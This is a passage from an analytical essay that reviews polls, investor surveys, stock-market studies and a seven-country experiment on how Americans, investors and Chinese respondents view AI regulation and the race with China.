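Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

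Only the message with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China made no clear difference to either answer. On average, people agreed weakly with both statements, and the correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. Many Americans evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

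This is only indirect evidence about support for safety rules. The second statement touches on them, but the first is about military spending, and people can want more of that as well as strict rules for companies. Even respondents who read no news item had read about the arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of an extra argument for staying ahead, not the effect of mentioning China.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, tested the race argument on AI limits in May 2024. Its report, *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), describes an online survey of 2,000 registered voters that the pollster McLaughlin & Associates carried out with Gingrich360. Voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. They then read that slowing AI in the United States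 could make China and the Chinese Communist Party the world leader in the technology, and were asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. China becoming the leader was the greater risk for 43 percent, and rapid development at home was for 36 percent.

Voters answered the first question again after being asked whether they trusted the party to keep an agreement on AI. Support for fast development rose by 14 points, and support for limits fell by 16.

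| Group | Limits, before | Limits, after | Fast, before | Fast, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66% | 50% | 19% | 33% |
| Democrats | 64% | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| Independents | 67% | 51% | 14% | 26% |
| Republicans | 66% | 50% | 19% | 35% |
| Gen Z | 55% | 53% | 34% | 35% |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Gen X | 65% | 46% | 16% | 36% |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | 14% | 30% |

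A shift of 14 points within a few minutes is large, but the survey had no control group that answered twice without reading about China. Some respondents take a repeated question as a hint to reconsider. More than three times as many voters had first chosen limits as had chosen speed, so such switching would raise support for speed even if the argument about China persuaded nobody. Other respondents stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of a real effect.

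The survey also measured opinion right after a one-sided argument. In an election campaign, voters would hear replies to it, and they might forget it by the time they voted. I would therefore read a result like this as a rough upper limit on how much the race argument changes opinion in practice. The effect could be larger if politicians repeated the argument for years.

Mentioning China barely changed young voters' answers, and two Fox polls suggest why. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development over a lead on China. Five months later, Fox asked whether AI rules should put the public interest or innovation first, without mentioning China, and young voters were the less cautious group. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 66 percent of voters under 30 chose the public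 interest, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and over. Young Americans seem more open to fast AI development than their elders, but competition with China is a poor way to persuade them to support it. The Gen Z group in the 2024 survey had only around 300 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The parties, by contrast, gave nearly the same answers in 2024, before and after hearing the argument about China. The AI Policy Institute's poll the next month also found no difference between them. The gaps of 12 to 20 points in the 2026 polls may therefore be fairly new, although the questions have also changed.

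A pollster could measure the effect of the race argument by giving it to a random half of a sample and asking everyone the same question about safety rules. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4.4 points, so a real shift of 14 points would be easy to detect. No one seems to have run such an experiment since Zhang and Dafoe.

### Agreeing on rules with other countries

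If the United States and China accepted the same safety rules, the rules would give neither an advantage. American voters are almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries or act independently. In a May 2026 poll, 51 percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose independence (Fox News, 2026). About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

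The AI Policy Institute found more support a month later, when it asked about working with other countries on "shared safety standards for the most advanced AI systems". The question included opponents' argument that such agreements could slow progress while adversaries like China carry on without restrictions. Still, 55 percent of voters were in favour and 26 percent against. Among Republicans, 49 percent were in favour and 33 percent against.

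The institute let people say they were not sure, but Fox did not. Leaving those people out, 68 percent of the institute's respondents favoured shared standards, 17 points more than chose coordination in the Fox poll. The institute's question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and mentioned coordinating with allies. Fox did not say which countries it meant, so some voters may have imagined taking instructions from Beijing. Vigers and Lall report that 61 percent of adults wanted to develop AI with a large or small group of allies and friendly countries, while only 14 percent wanted the United States to work alone.

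Americans are more doubtful about an agreement that includes China. In the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. The share was 66 percent among Democrats and 82 percent among Republicans. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had been less pessimistic, but they were asked whether the United States and China could cooperate, which is an easier question than whether China would keep its word. On average, they put the chance of cooperation at between 40 and 48 percent, depending on the AI governance problem.

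### China as a reason for rules

Worry about China does not always reduce support for regulation. In the institute's 2026 poll, 70 percent of voters supported requiring AI companies to protect their models against foreign governments, and 14 percent opposed it. Respondents were told that the requirement could be costly and could slow development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support it (71 percent to 65), the reverse of the usual pattern. They were also more likely to support export controls (72 percent to 61).

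When the institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. People who make the race argument treat these goals as one because they think developers' freedom keeps the country ahead. Most voters apparently saw the goals as separate, or at least were willing to rank them. A politician who wants tighter rules can therefore appeal to fear of China as Sacks does, but by talking about theft and misuse instead of speed.

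### Does it matter who pays for the poll?

Polls by sponsors with opposite interests have found similar levels of support for restricting AI exports. In a December 2024 poll by the industry group TechNet and Morning Consult, 62 percent of adults supported banning the export of AI products to hostile foreign countries (Axios, 2024). The AI Policy Institute found 63 percent support in 2024 for making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries, and 64 percent support in 2026 for export controls.

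The share of voters who prefer speed is about as stable. It was 19 percent in the Fox poll of December 2025, in the institute's question about foreign competitors, and in the conservative survey of 2024 before voters read about China. Gallup, whose partner cares about competitiveness, found only 9 percent, so safety advocates have evidently not been inventing the public's caution.

Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose. In TechNet's poll, three in five adults said AI would improve the country's ability to compete. People can believe this and still want safety tests, so the result doesn't show support for light-touch regulation, even though it seems to.

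*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which guardrails on AI were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that wants to protect copyright, commissioned the poll. Many people hold both views, and the comparison doesn't show which one they would give up.

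A poll's sponsor can also affect the result by leaving out an answer. In May 2026 ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters how the federal government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41 percent chose government approval before release, and 9 percent chose neither. This doesn't show that 91 percent of Republicans want the government to check AI models before release, because the poll didn't offer voluntary review as an alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which also wants stricter rules, did offer it the next month, and 62 percent of Republicans wanted compulsory review.

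ARI introduced another question by saying that Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". Respondents who accept that premise face no trade-off, because China would be under the same rules.

The most telling results are those that go against the sponsor's preference. America's New Majority Project advised readers that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions on AI development". But the voters it polled still preferred limits to rapid development, by 50 percent to 33, after reading about that threat and no opposing arguments. The group admitted in its advice that "rapid development is still a minority position".

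## Do investors want light regulation of AI?

Investors' views on AI rules are much harder to measure than the public's. No one seems to have asked a large, representative sample of investors whether they want binding safety rules for developers. In the small surveys that come closest, most investors favoured some regulation, and far more worried about safety than about the United States falling behind. Some well-known American investors campaign for light rules, but their views may not be typical of investors.

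On the eve of Trump's May 2026 visit to Xi Jinping in Beijing, Aaj TV ran a news-agency analysis under a headline that gives a different impression, *Investors say they want Trump and Xi to stay out of AI's way* (2026). The analysis quotes four people by name, plus a Goldman Sachs note about China's currency. Three of the four work for Chinese investment firms, and the fourth, an American strategist, hoped Trump could get Xi to put pressure on Iran.

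None of the four mentioned safety rules or said the two presidents should leave AI alone. Zeng Wanping of Beijing Monolith Fund Management came closest, calling AI "the only thing worth monitoring". But Zeng mainly wanted to know whether the United States would let Nvidia sell more advanced chips in China, which is a question about export controls. Investors don't all want the same answer, because more Nvidia chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers, and many of the fund managers in the article had bet on China becoming self-sufficient in AI.

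### Three surveys of about 100 investors

The best evidence comes from Just Capital, which also ran the August 2026 poll about a pause. It surveyed investors in autumn 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, and asked corporate leaders and the public many of the same questions.

In the first survey, respondents said which policies the government should adopt "even if they may slow business innovation or increase cost". Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) reports that at least 79 percent of investors supported policies against misinformation, and 72 percent supported measures such as watermarks on AI-generated content. Investors were less keen on taxing AI or paying for longer support for workers who lose their jobs to it.

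Investors were selective about regulation rather than against it. The public wanted a broader set of rules than investors did, with majorities for every policy on the list. But no policy got more than 76 percent support from the public, and investors' favourite policy got at least as much from investors.

The policies that investors liked best mostly regulate how AI is used. Watermarks, for example, help people recognize AI-generated content, and they cost a developer much less than an outside audit or a delayed release. An investor could support watermarks and still oppose mandatory safety tests.

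In January, Just Capital added a more general question about regulation. Its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) reports that 79 percent of investors and 78 percent of corporate leaders wanted more regulatory oversight for AI than social media has had, compared with 59 percent of the public. The remaining investors split almost evenly between wanting the same amount of oversight and wanting less.

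Someone could want more oversight of AI than of social media and still favour light regulation, because American social media platforms developed under few legal duties. Just Capital suggests that investors and corporate leaders may want clear rules and a level playing field. Many of them may also see AI from the buyer's side. The corporate leaders came from organisations with at least 500 employees, and most such organisations use AI without building frontier models. Safety rules for developers might protect these companies more than they burden them.

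All three surveys also measured how worried investors were about different problems. In the table, "highly concerned" means a score of 8 or more on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Share of investors who | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| were highly concerned about safety and security | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| were highly concerned about social stability | 58% | 38% | 55% |
| were highly concerned about competition and growth | 32% | 18% | 20% |
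| wanted companies to spend over 5% of their AI investment on safety | 57% | 49% | 56% |
| expected AI to be good for society overall | 80% | 94% | 76% |

Safety scored 30 to 42 points higher than competition every time, so investors are evidently not preoccupied with losing a race to China. The question about competition asked how concerned they were that the United States was moving too slowly to win the global AI race. An investor who expects the United States to win has little reason for concern, and might even think it will win because its rules are light. The low scores for competition therefore don't show that investors would give up the lead for the sake of safety.

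"Safety" also covered several dangers. When Just Capital asked investors in 2025 to rank five of them, 66 percent put disinformation in their top two, 64 percent put malicious use, and only 12 percent put loss of control over AI. Investors with these priorities might support testing whether a model helps people commit crimes but see less need for rules about AI systems that escape human control.

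The answers about spending are harder to connect to regulation, because an investor can want companies to spend more on safety without wanting a law that requires it. The spending in question excludes infrastructure such as data centres. Roughly half of investors or more wanted over 5 percent of the money to go to safety, close to the 59 percent among the public in both 2026 surveys, but most corporate leaders thought 5 percent or less was enough.

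### How far to trust these numbers

The first group of investors came from the guest list of an annual investment conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity. Of the 98 who answered, 56 were institutional investors, who manage money for organisations such as pension funds, and the rest were analysts or had other jobs. People who go to a charity's investment conference may care more than other investors about how AI affects society.

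Just Capital found investors for the two later surveys through NewtonX, a firm that recruits professionals for market research. About half of these investors were portfolio managers or directors. The first survey is hard to compare with the later two because its investors came from a different source, so the drop in concern about safety from 62 to 50 percent may not reflect a change in investors' views.

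These samples were not random, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 points, or about 14 points for a change between two such samples. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) attributes the return to 62 percent in April to alarming news about AI, including Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. That may be right, but the 12-point rise could also be chance. The 17-point rise in concern about social stability is a little more than chance would usually produce.

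Comparisons with the public have a different problem, which is that the first survey covered all adults, while the two in 2026 left out people who neither used AI nor were interested in it. That excluded 28 percent of adults in January and 20 percent in April. Those people probably want regulation more than most, since Annenberg found that people who hadn't used AI recently were more likely than heavy users to say the government had done too little.

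Excluding these adults can't account for the result on social media, though. If all of them had wanted more oversight, the public's figure would have risen from 59 percent to about 70 percent, still below the investors' 79 percent. The gap might shrink to almost nothing with a different sample of investors, but these figures hardly suggest that investors want less regulation than everyone else.

### What the larger surveys asked instead

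Several firms have surveyed many more investors about AI, but mostly about its effect on markets. For *Investors Believe in AI* (2026), the consulting firm BCG surveyed 544 investors on three continents in March and April 2026. Forty-five percent named "AI development and regulation" as one of the three factors most likely to move their region's stock market that year, up 22 percentage points from 2024, according to BCG.

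BCG combined development and regulation in one answer, so an investor excited about new models and another afraid of new laws would both have chosen it. BCG also asked whether the market was pricing this factor correctly, and 56 percent said the market was too optimistic. Some of them may have expected stricter rules than other investors did, and others may have expected AI to earn less money. Neither expectation would show which rules they wanted.

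In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, 28 percent of 198 managers named an "AI bubble" as the biggest tail risk in June 2026, up from 5 percent in April (Dew 2026, *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers*). A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage to markets. A new law could burst a bubble, but so could disappointing profits or higher interest rates.

The asset manager Janus Henderson found similar worries among the investors it surveyed. *Investor Survey* (McNurney, 2026) reports that they most often feared AI would not live up to the hype, followed by high share prices, ethical issues and the prospect that a few dominant firms would take most of the returns. Regulation was not among the leading concerns listed, and it probably would have been if investors thought strict rules were the main threat to their AI holdings.

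The trading platform eToro asked 11,000 retail investors, who invest their own money, which country was best placed to lead the AI race. Worldwide, 47 percent chose China and 46 percent the United States. Among Americans, 63 percent chose the United States and 41 percent China (Sikder, 2026, *47% of Retail Investors Put China Ahead of US in AI Race*). The American shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have chosen both.

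In the Pew survey of the same month, only 12 percent of American adults said the United States was ahead. Pew asked which country was more advanced now and let people answer that the countries were equal or that they weren't sure, so the two results differ less than they seem to. But American investors may well be more confident than other Americans, which would help explain why so few investors in Just Capital's surveys worried about competition.

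### Investors with different interests

A rule that costs AI developers money doesn't cost all investors the same. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 5 percent, a pension fund with 10 percent of its money in those companies and 90 percent in the rest of the economy would lose 0.5 percent. The fund would still gain overall if the rule raised the value of its other investments by 0.6 percent, perhaps by preventing cyberattacks. A venture fund that owned only AI start-ups would lose the full 5 percent.

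Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, are closer to the second case. AI received 64.5 percent of the money they invested in the United States in 2025, according to their trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). In June 2025, the NVCA supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its *State AI Moratorium Letter* (2025) warned that conflicting state laws would drive capital and talent abroad while China was "rapidly advancing strategic AI ambitions".

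That is the race argument, but NVCA used it to argue for preemption, and it also praised Congress for working on a national framework. Its later position sounds milder. On its AI policy page, NVCA calls for a national strategy that "addresses frontier model safety" and for "targeted" preemption where appropriate. It does not say there whether developers should have binding duties, so a supporter of voluntary commitments could agree with all of it. NVCA is also a trade body, so it represents firms rather than a sample of individual investors.

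A survey of 56 venture capitalists in several countries found that 73 percent thought companies with more responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83 percent of those with more than five years' experience (Fehlinger 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Three organisations that promote responsible investment ran the survey together, and investors who already care about the subject were probably more willing to take part.

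The result doesn't show support for regulation, because someone who believes that responsible companies make more money may conclude that the market will reward safety without any law. But ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that the same investors were struggling to apply this belief to their decisions. If they can't tell which companies are responsible, the market can't reward those companies reliably, and common standards or compulsory disclosure might help.

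Large institutions that own shares in listed companies are closer to the imaginary pension fund. Many have stewardship teams, which question and press those companies. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, mostly from such teams. Participants discussed what investors could do about AI governance and what help they would need. These questions assume that investors should do something, so the project provides little evidence of how common that view is among institutions.

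PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, argues that missing evidence "cannot be an excuse for inaction" on AI, and that investors can give policymakers useful data and support calls for urgent action. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, has written a framework for judging how companies govern AI. When Diligent, which sells governance software, asked how investors could make up for slow regulation, Railpen encouraged others to use the framework.

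These institutions plainly don't want governments to leave AI unregulated. But the institutions that publish frameworks and join networks are those that care most, just as the venture firms that lobby hardest are those with the most to lose from strict rules. Nobody knows how many investors hold views between these two groups.

### What share prices did when rules arrived

Researchers can also study what investors do with their money. In an event study, they compare how shares moved after some piece of news with how they would normally have moved. One common method calculates an abnormal return for each day:

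abnormal return = actual return − [risk-free return + β × (market return − risk-free return)]

The risk-free return is what a safe investment such as a short-term government bond pays. β measures how strongly a share usually moves with the whole market. If β is 1.5 and the market gains 2 percentage points more than the safe investment, the share should gain 3 percentage points more than the safe investment. The abnormal return is the difference between the share's actual return and this expected return, and researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days.

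Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, applied this method to the executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Shen ranked companies by how often AI came up when their managers spoke with financial analysts. In the ten days after the order, the fifth of companies that discussed AI most did 1.84 percentage points worse than the fifth that discussed it least. The gap shrank when Shen left out large firms.

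Investors may therefore have expected the order to reduce the profits of big companies that were already far along with AI. For comparison, the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier had given companies with high AI exposure an advantage of 1.49 points. But the order was a single event, and other news could have affected the same companies during the ten days.

Italy took a harsher step in March 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 8.7 percent worse. Investors evidently thought these companies would suffer without the tool. This is little evidence of how investors view safety rules, which would usually leave a product on sale once it has passed its tests.

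When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, companies that had a large presence in the EU and were quickly hiring AI staff earned higher returns than others, according to *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study from the International Monetary Fund. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, where the proposed rules were strictest. The study concludes that investors valued these companies' experience with European regulation.

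Strict rules can thus benefit shareholders if their company copes with them better than its rivals do. But the study compares companies with each other. If the proposal had lowered the value of all of them, those with experience in Europe could still have done better than the others by losing less.

Some investors may care more about knowing the rules than about how strict they are. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure news about four kinds of AI risk. Only news about misinformation was reliably linked to share returns. Shares that did well when such news unexpectedly increased earned about half a percent more per month than shares that did badly, after adjusting for other common influences on returns.

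Despite its name, the misinformation measure peaked mainly around major news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act or new American executive orders. Yanhui Shen infers that such news made policy clearer, and that investors demand a higher return on companies that suffer when policy is uncertain. This fits the NVCA's complaint about conflicting state laws.

But the peaks also included news about companies' voluntary safety commitments. A clear law and a clear decision to have no law could both reduce uncertainty, so we can't tell from the study which one investors would prefer. Shen also inferred the link to clarity from reading the articles behind the peaks, and did not measure clarity directly.

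### How shareholders vote on AI

Shareholders can tell a company more directly what they want by voting on proposals at its annual meeting. In 2024, a proposal for Apple to be more open about its use of AI won 37.5 percent of the votes, according to Sustainable Investor. Investors also proposed that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, do more to stop generative AI from spreading misinformation.

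No AI proposal had passed when Sodali, a firm that advises companies on dealing with shareholders, reviewed them, but they had attracted nearly twice as much support as comparable proposals on environmental, social and governance issues. A proposal can also fail even if most investors support it, because some shareholders have far more votes than others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry more than half of the votes, so a proposal he opposes can't pass.

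These votes show that a large minority of shareholders want to know more about what companies do with AI. They are weaker evidence of what shareholders think about regulation. A shareholder may want a report from Apple because they think a law would be worse, or because there is no law yet. Votes also count shares rather than people, so a few large fund managers can decide the result. One person quoted in Sustainable Investor expected institutions to press companies about adopting AI far more often than about governing it.

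### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell several times in autumn 2026, sometimes after political news. On 14 September, after heads of leading AI companies backed calls for slower development, Nvidia lost 3.3 percent and its rival AMD 4 percent, as The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell only about half a percent, or 147 points according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

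The Nasdaq fell about five times as much, 2.58 percent, in one day in October without any such call. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about how much companies were spending on AI infrastructure.

The biggest fall came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Nvidia fell 9 percent and AMD 15 percent during the day, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow the building of AI infrastructure. They also worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off.

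The political fear behind the fall in tech stocks was about data centres, so the fall doesn't show that investors oppose AI regulation in general. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 percent of the data-centre capacity expected to be added in the United States in 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also links the fall to voters' rejection of data centres. A limit on construction directly reduces chip sales, whereas a duty to test models before release would reduce them only if it made developers train fewer or smaller models.

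The causes are also hard to separate. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Investors could have been reacting to the election, to doubts about the company's finances, or to both, since a heavily indebted company suffers more if it can't build.

Even if a safety rule had clearly caused the whole fall, the fall could show only that investors expected the rule to be costly, not whether they thought it was worth the cost. A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect. If a rule will cost a company 5 percent of its future profits, investors who support the rule and investors who oppose it should both value the shares about 5 percent lower. Supporters gain nothing by refusing to sell below the old price, because their decision doesn't affect whether the rule passes.

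In April 2026, 77 percent of the investors in Just Capital's mid-year survey supported requiring data-centre operators to compensate local communities for higher energy costs and environmental damage, about the same share as among the public. Some of those investors may well have sold chip shares in November. Requiring compensation is a milder measure than stopping operators from building, and a fund manager could have supported both measures and still sold.

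## What do people in China and other countries want?

People in China seem to want AI regulated about as much as Americans do. Americans clearly prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation, while Chinese respondents show little preference between the two and care more that the government, rather than companies, writes the rules.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in seven countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each. The survey company Dynata recruited the respondents from its online panels and weighted the answers by age, gender and education.

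### How the experiment worked

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Here, each package was a proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

- The goal was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would be either national or international.

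Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks.

Because the features varied at random, the proposals aimed at safety were otherwise much like those aimed at innovation. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the goal:

effect of safety = share of safety proposals chosen − share of innovation proposals chosen

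Across all seven countries, people chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals, a difference of 12.5 percentage points before rounding. The other two features each made a difference of only about 3 points.

The 12.5-point gap understates how strongly people preferred safety, because both proposals in a pair often had the same goal. There were eight possible packages, and the survey never paired a package with itself, so each could be paired with three that had the same goal and four that had the other one. When the goals differed, the gap was therefore about 12.5 × 7/4, or 22 points, so people chose the safety proposal by roughly 61 percent to 39.

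Respondents could not choose to have no new rules, although they could choose self-regulation by technology firms, which comes close to light-touch regulation. The proposals didn't mention a rival country, so the experiment didn't test the argument about an AI race between countries.

### How much regulation people want

Before comparing proposals, respondents rated how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the average answer in each country. The other columns show the effect of each feature in percentage points, and a negative number means people preferred the opposite.

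| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3† | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4† |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0† | +7.0 |
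| India | 4.77 | +3.0† | +1.6† | +5.4 |

† Chance could explain the difference from zero.

China has the highest score, but its lead over the United Kingdom is small enough to be chance. Its lead over the United States is too large to be chance, but it may reflect who took the survey. Support for regulation rises with income, and only 11 percent of the Chinese respondents had low incomes by their country's standards, compared with about half of the Americans. By the study's estimates, this income difference alone would put China about 0.2 points ahead, which is the whole gap. When Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for income, age, education and several attitudes, support in the two countries was almost identical.

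Older and better-educated people also wanted regulation more, as did people who knew more about AI or saw it mainly as a risk. Gender, occupation, political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. The result for ideology differs from American polls, in which Democrats usually want more regulation than Republicans, but Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on economic questions such as equality and public ownership, and they pooled all seven countries. Everything they measured, including country of residence, explained only about 15 percent of the variation in support.

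### Which rules people prefer in China and the United States

When two proposals had different goals, Americans chose safety over innovation about 65 percent of the time, and Chinese respondents did so about 51 percent of the time. The slight Chinese lean toward safety became statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights. A nearly even split does not necessarily mean that Chinese respondents were indifferent, since half of them could care a lot about safety and the other half just as much about innovation.

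When a pair offered both options, Chinese respondents chose to have government rather than technology firms write the rules about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for Americans. The American result fits the Fox News polls, in which many voters gave the industry a large role. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones, especially in warfare.

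Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated how people would respond to each of the eight complete packages. Chinese respondents most liked national rules written by the government, whatever the goal of the rules. Americans were least likely to choose national rules that technology firms write to promote innovation, the package that Lundgren and Tallberg consider closest to current American policy. On these three features, American opinion is further from American policy than Chinese opinion is from Chinese policy.

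### How optimists can want more rules

In most surveys, people in China are far more positive about AI than Americans. In 2025, 84 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and services, compared with 38 percent of Americans, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Stanford report also says that 78 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 percent worldwide.

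People can be excited about a technology without fully trusting it, and those who rely on it have a reason to want it regulated. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, found that 83 percent of people in China were excited about AI. It also found that 79 percent did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it surveyed.

Optimism also seems to affect which rules people want more than whether they want any. In the seven-country study, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation was only 0.11 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). All else equal, people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity supported regulation slightly more than people who saw it as neither an opportunity nor a risk. But those who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly. China was the most optimistic of the seven countries,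 which may explain why its respondents wanted regulation but didn't insist that it put safety first.

A comparison with Germany also suggests that Chinese optimists do not ignore risks. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to judge future uses and effects of AI. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about the benefits for society. But in their overall judgments they gave perceived risks about as much weight as perceived benefits, while the Germans gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks. Both groups were small convenience samples, so the result is only suggestive.

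Regulation may be one cause of Chinese optimism about AI. A Bloomberg analysis cited by 凤凰网 argues that the Chinese and American publics differ mainly over whether ordinary people will share in the gains from AI and whether technology companies obey the government. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists stronger legal safeguards among the possible reasons. Xinhua has an interest in crediting the government, and it doesn't name the survey behind its figure that 69 percent of Chinese people think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks.

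The idea is still plausible, because people in other countries that are optimistic about AI also tend to trust their regulators. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian countries are among the most optimistic about AI and also trust their own governments most to regulate it responsibly, with 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia. The United States had the lowest trust of any country surveyed, at 31 percent. These figures don't establish what causes what. People might relax about AI because they trust the government, or they might trust most institutions and most new technology.

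### What Chinese survey answers can show

Online surveys in China probably overrepresent educated, urban people, a problem Stanford HAI warns of in emerging economies generally. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, 46 percent of the Chinese respondents had a university degree or expected to get one. Weighting could reduce that share only to about a third, still far above the share among all Chinese adults.

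That matters because, across the seven countries, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety (by 8.5 points) and a stronger preference for government over technology firms (by 8.6 points) than respondents with none of these. If the same is true within China, a sample with more farmers and factory workers would probably care more about safety and favour government over technology firms less strongly.

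People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people in other countries did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mostly to response style. Response style could also have raised China's score of 5.59 for agreeing that AI requires regulation. It can't have affected the choices between two proposals, since choosing one means rejecting the other. The Chinese respondents weren't unusually careless, since 69 percent of them passed a trick question that checked whether people were reading, compared with 57 percent of Americans.

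A harder problem is that some people in China may be careful about what they say about the state in a survey. The introduction to this one said that researchers at two Swedish universities were running it, and a cautious person might not want to tell foreigners that companies should write the rules instead of the government. Agreeing that AI requires regulation was also a safe answer, because the Chinese government says so too.

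Caution could therefore explain part of the strong Chinese preference for government rules. It explains the preference for national rules less well, because Beijing publicly promotes international AI governance. The government wants both safety and innovation, so neither was obviously the safe answer.

One study provides some evidence that Chinese respondents don't simply approve of whatever the state does. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared attitudes to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Chinese participants found AI-powered surveillance more acceptable and less risky than Europeans and Americans did, but the three groups gave similar answers about conventional surveillance. If the Chinese participants were answering only out of caution or politeness, they should have been more positive about conventional surveillance too.

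Honest answers may also reflect what people have read. An earlier Chinese study by Cui and Wu, which Brauner and colleagues review, found that media use was linked to how people saw the benefits of AI but not its risks. This may be because state-controlled media present AI in a positive light.

Polling by the communications firm Edelman suggests that people in China are more than twice as likely as Americans to trust AI, but reports differ on the Chinese figure. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) gives 87 percent, while 凤凰网 gives 72 percent. Both report 32 percent for the United States. The Chinese figures may come from different questions or dates.

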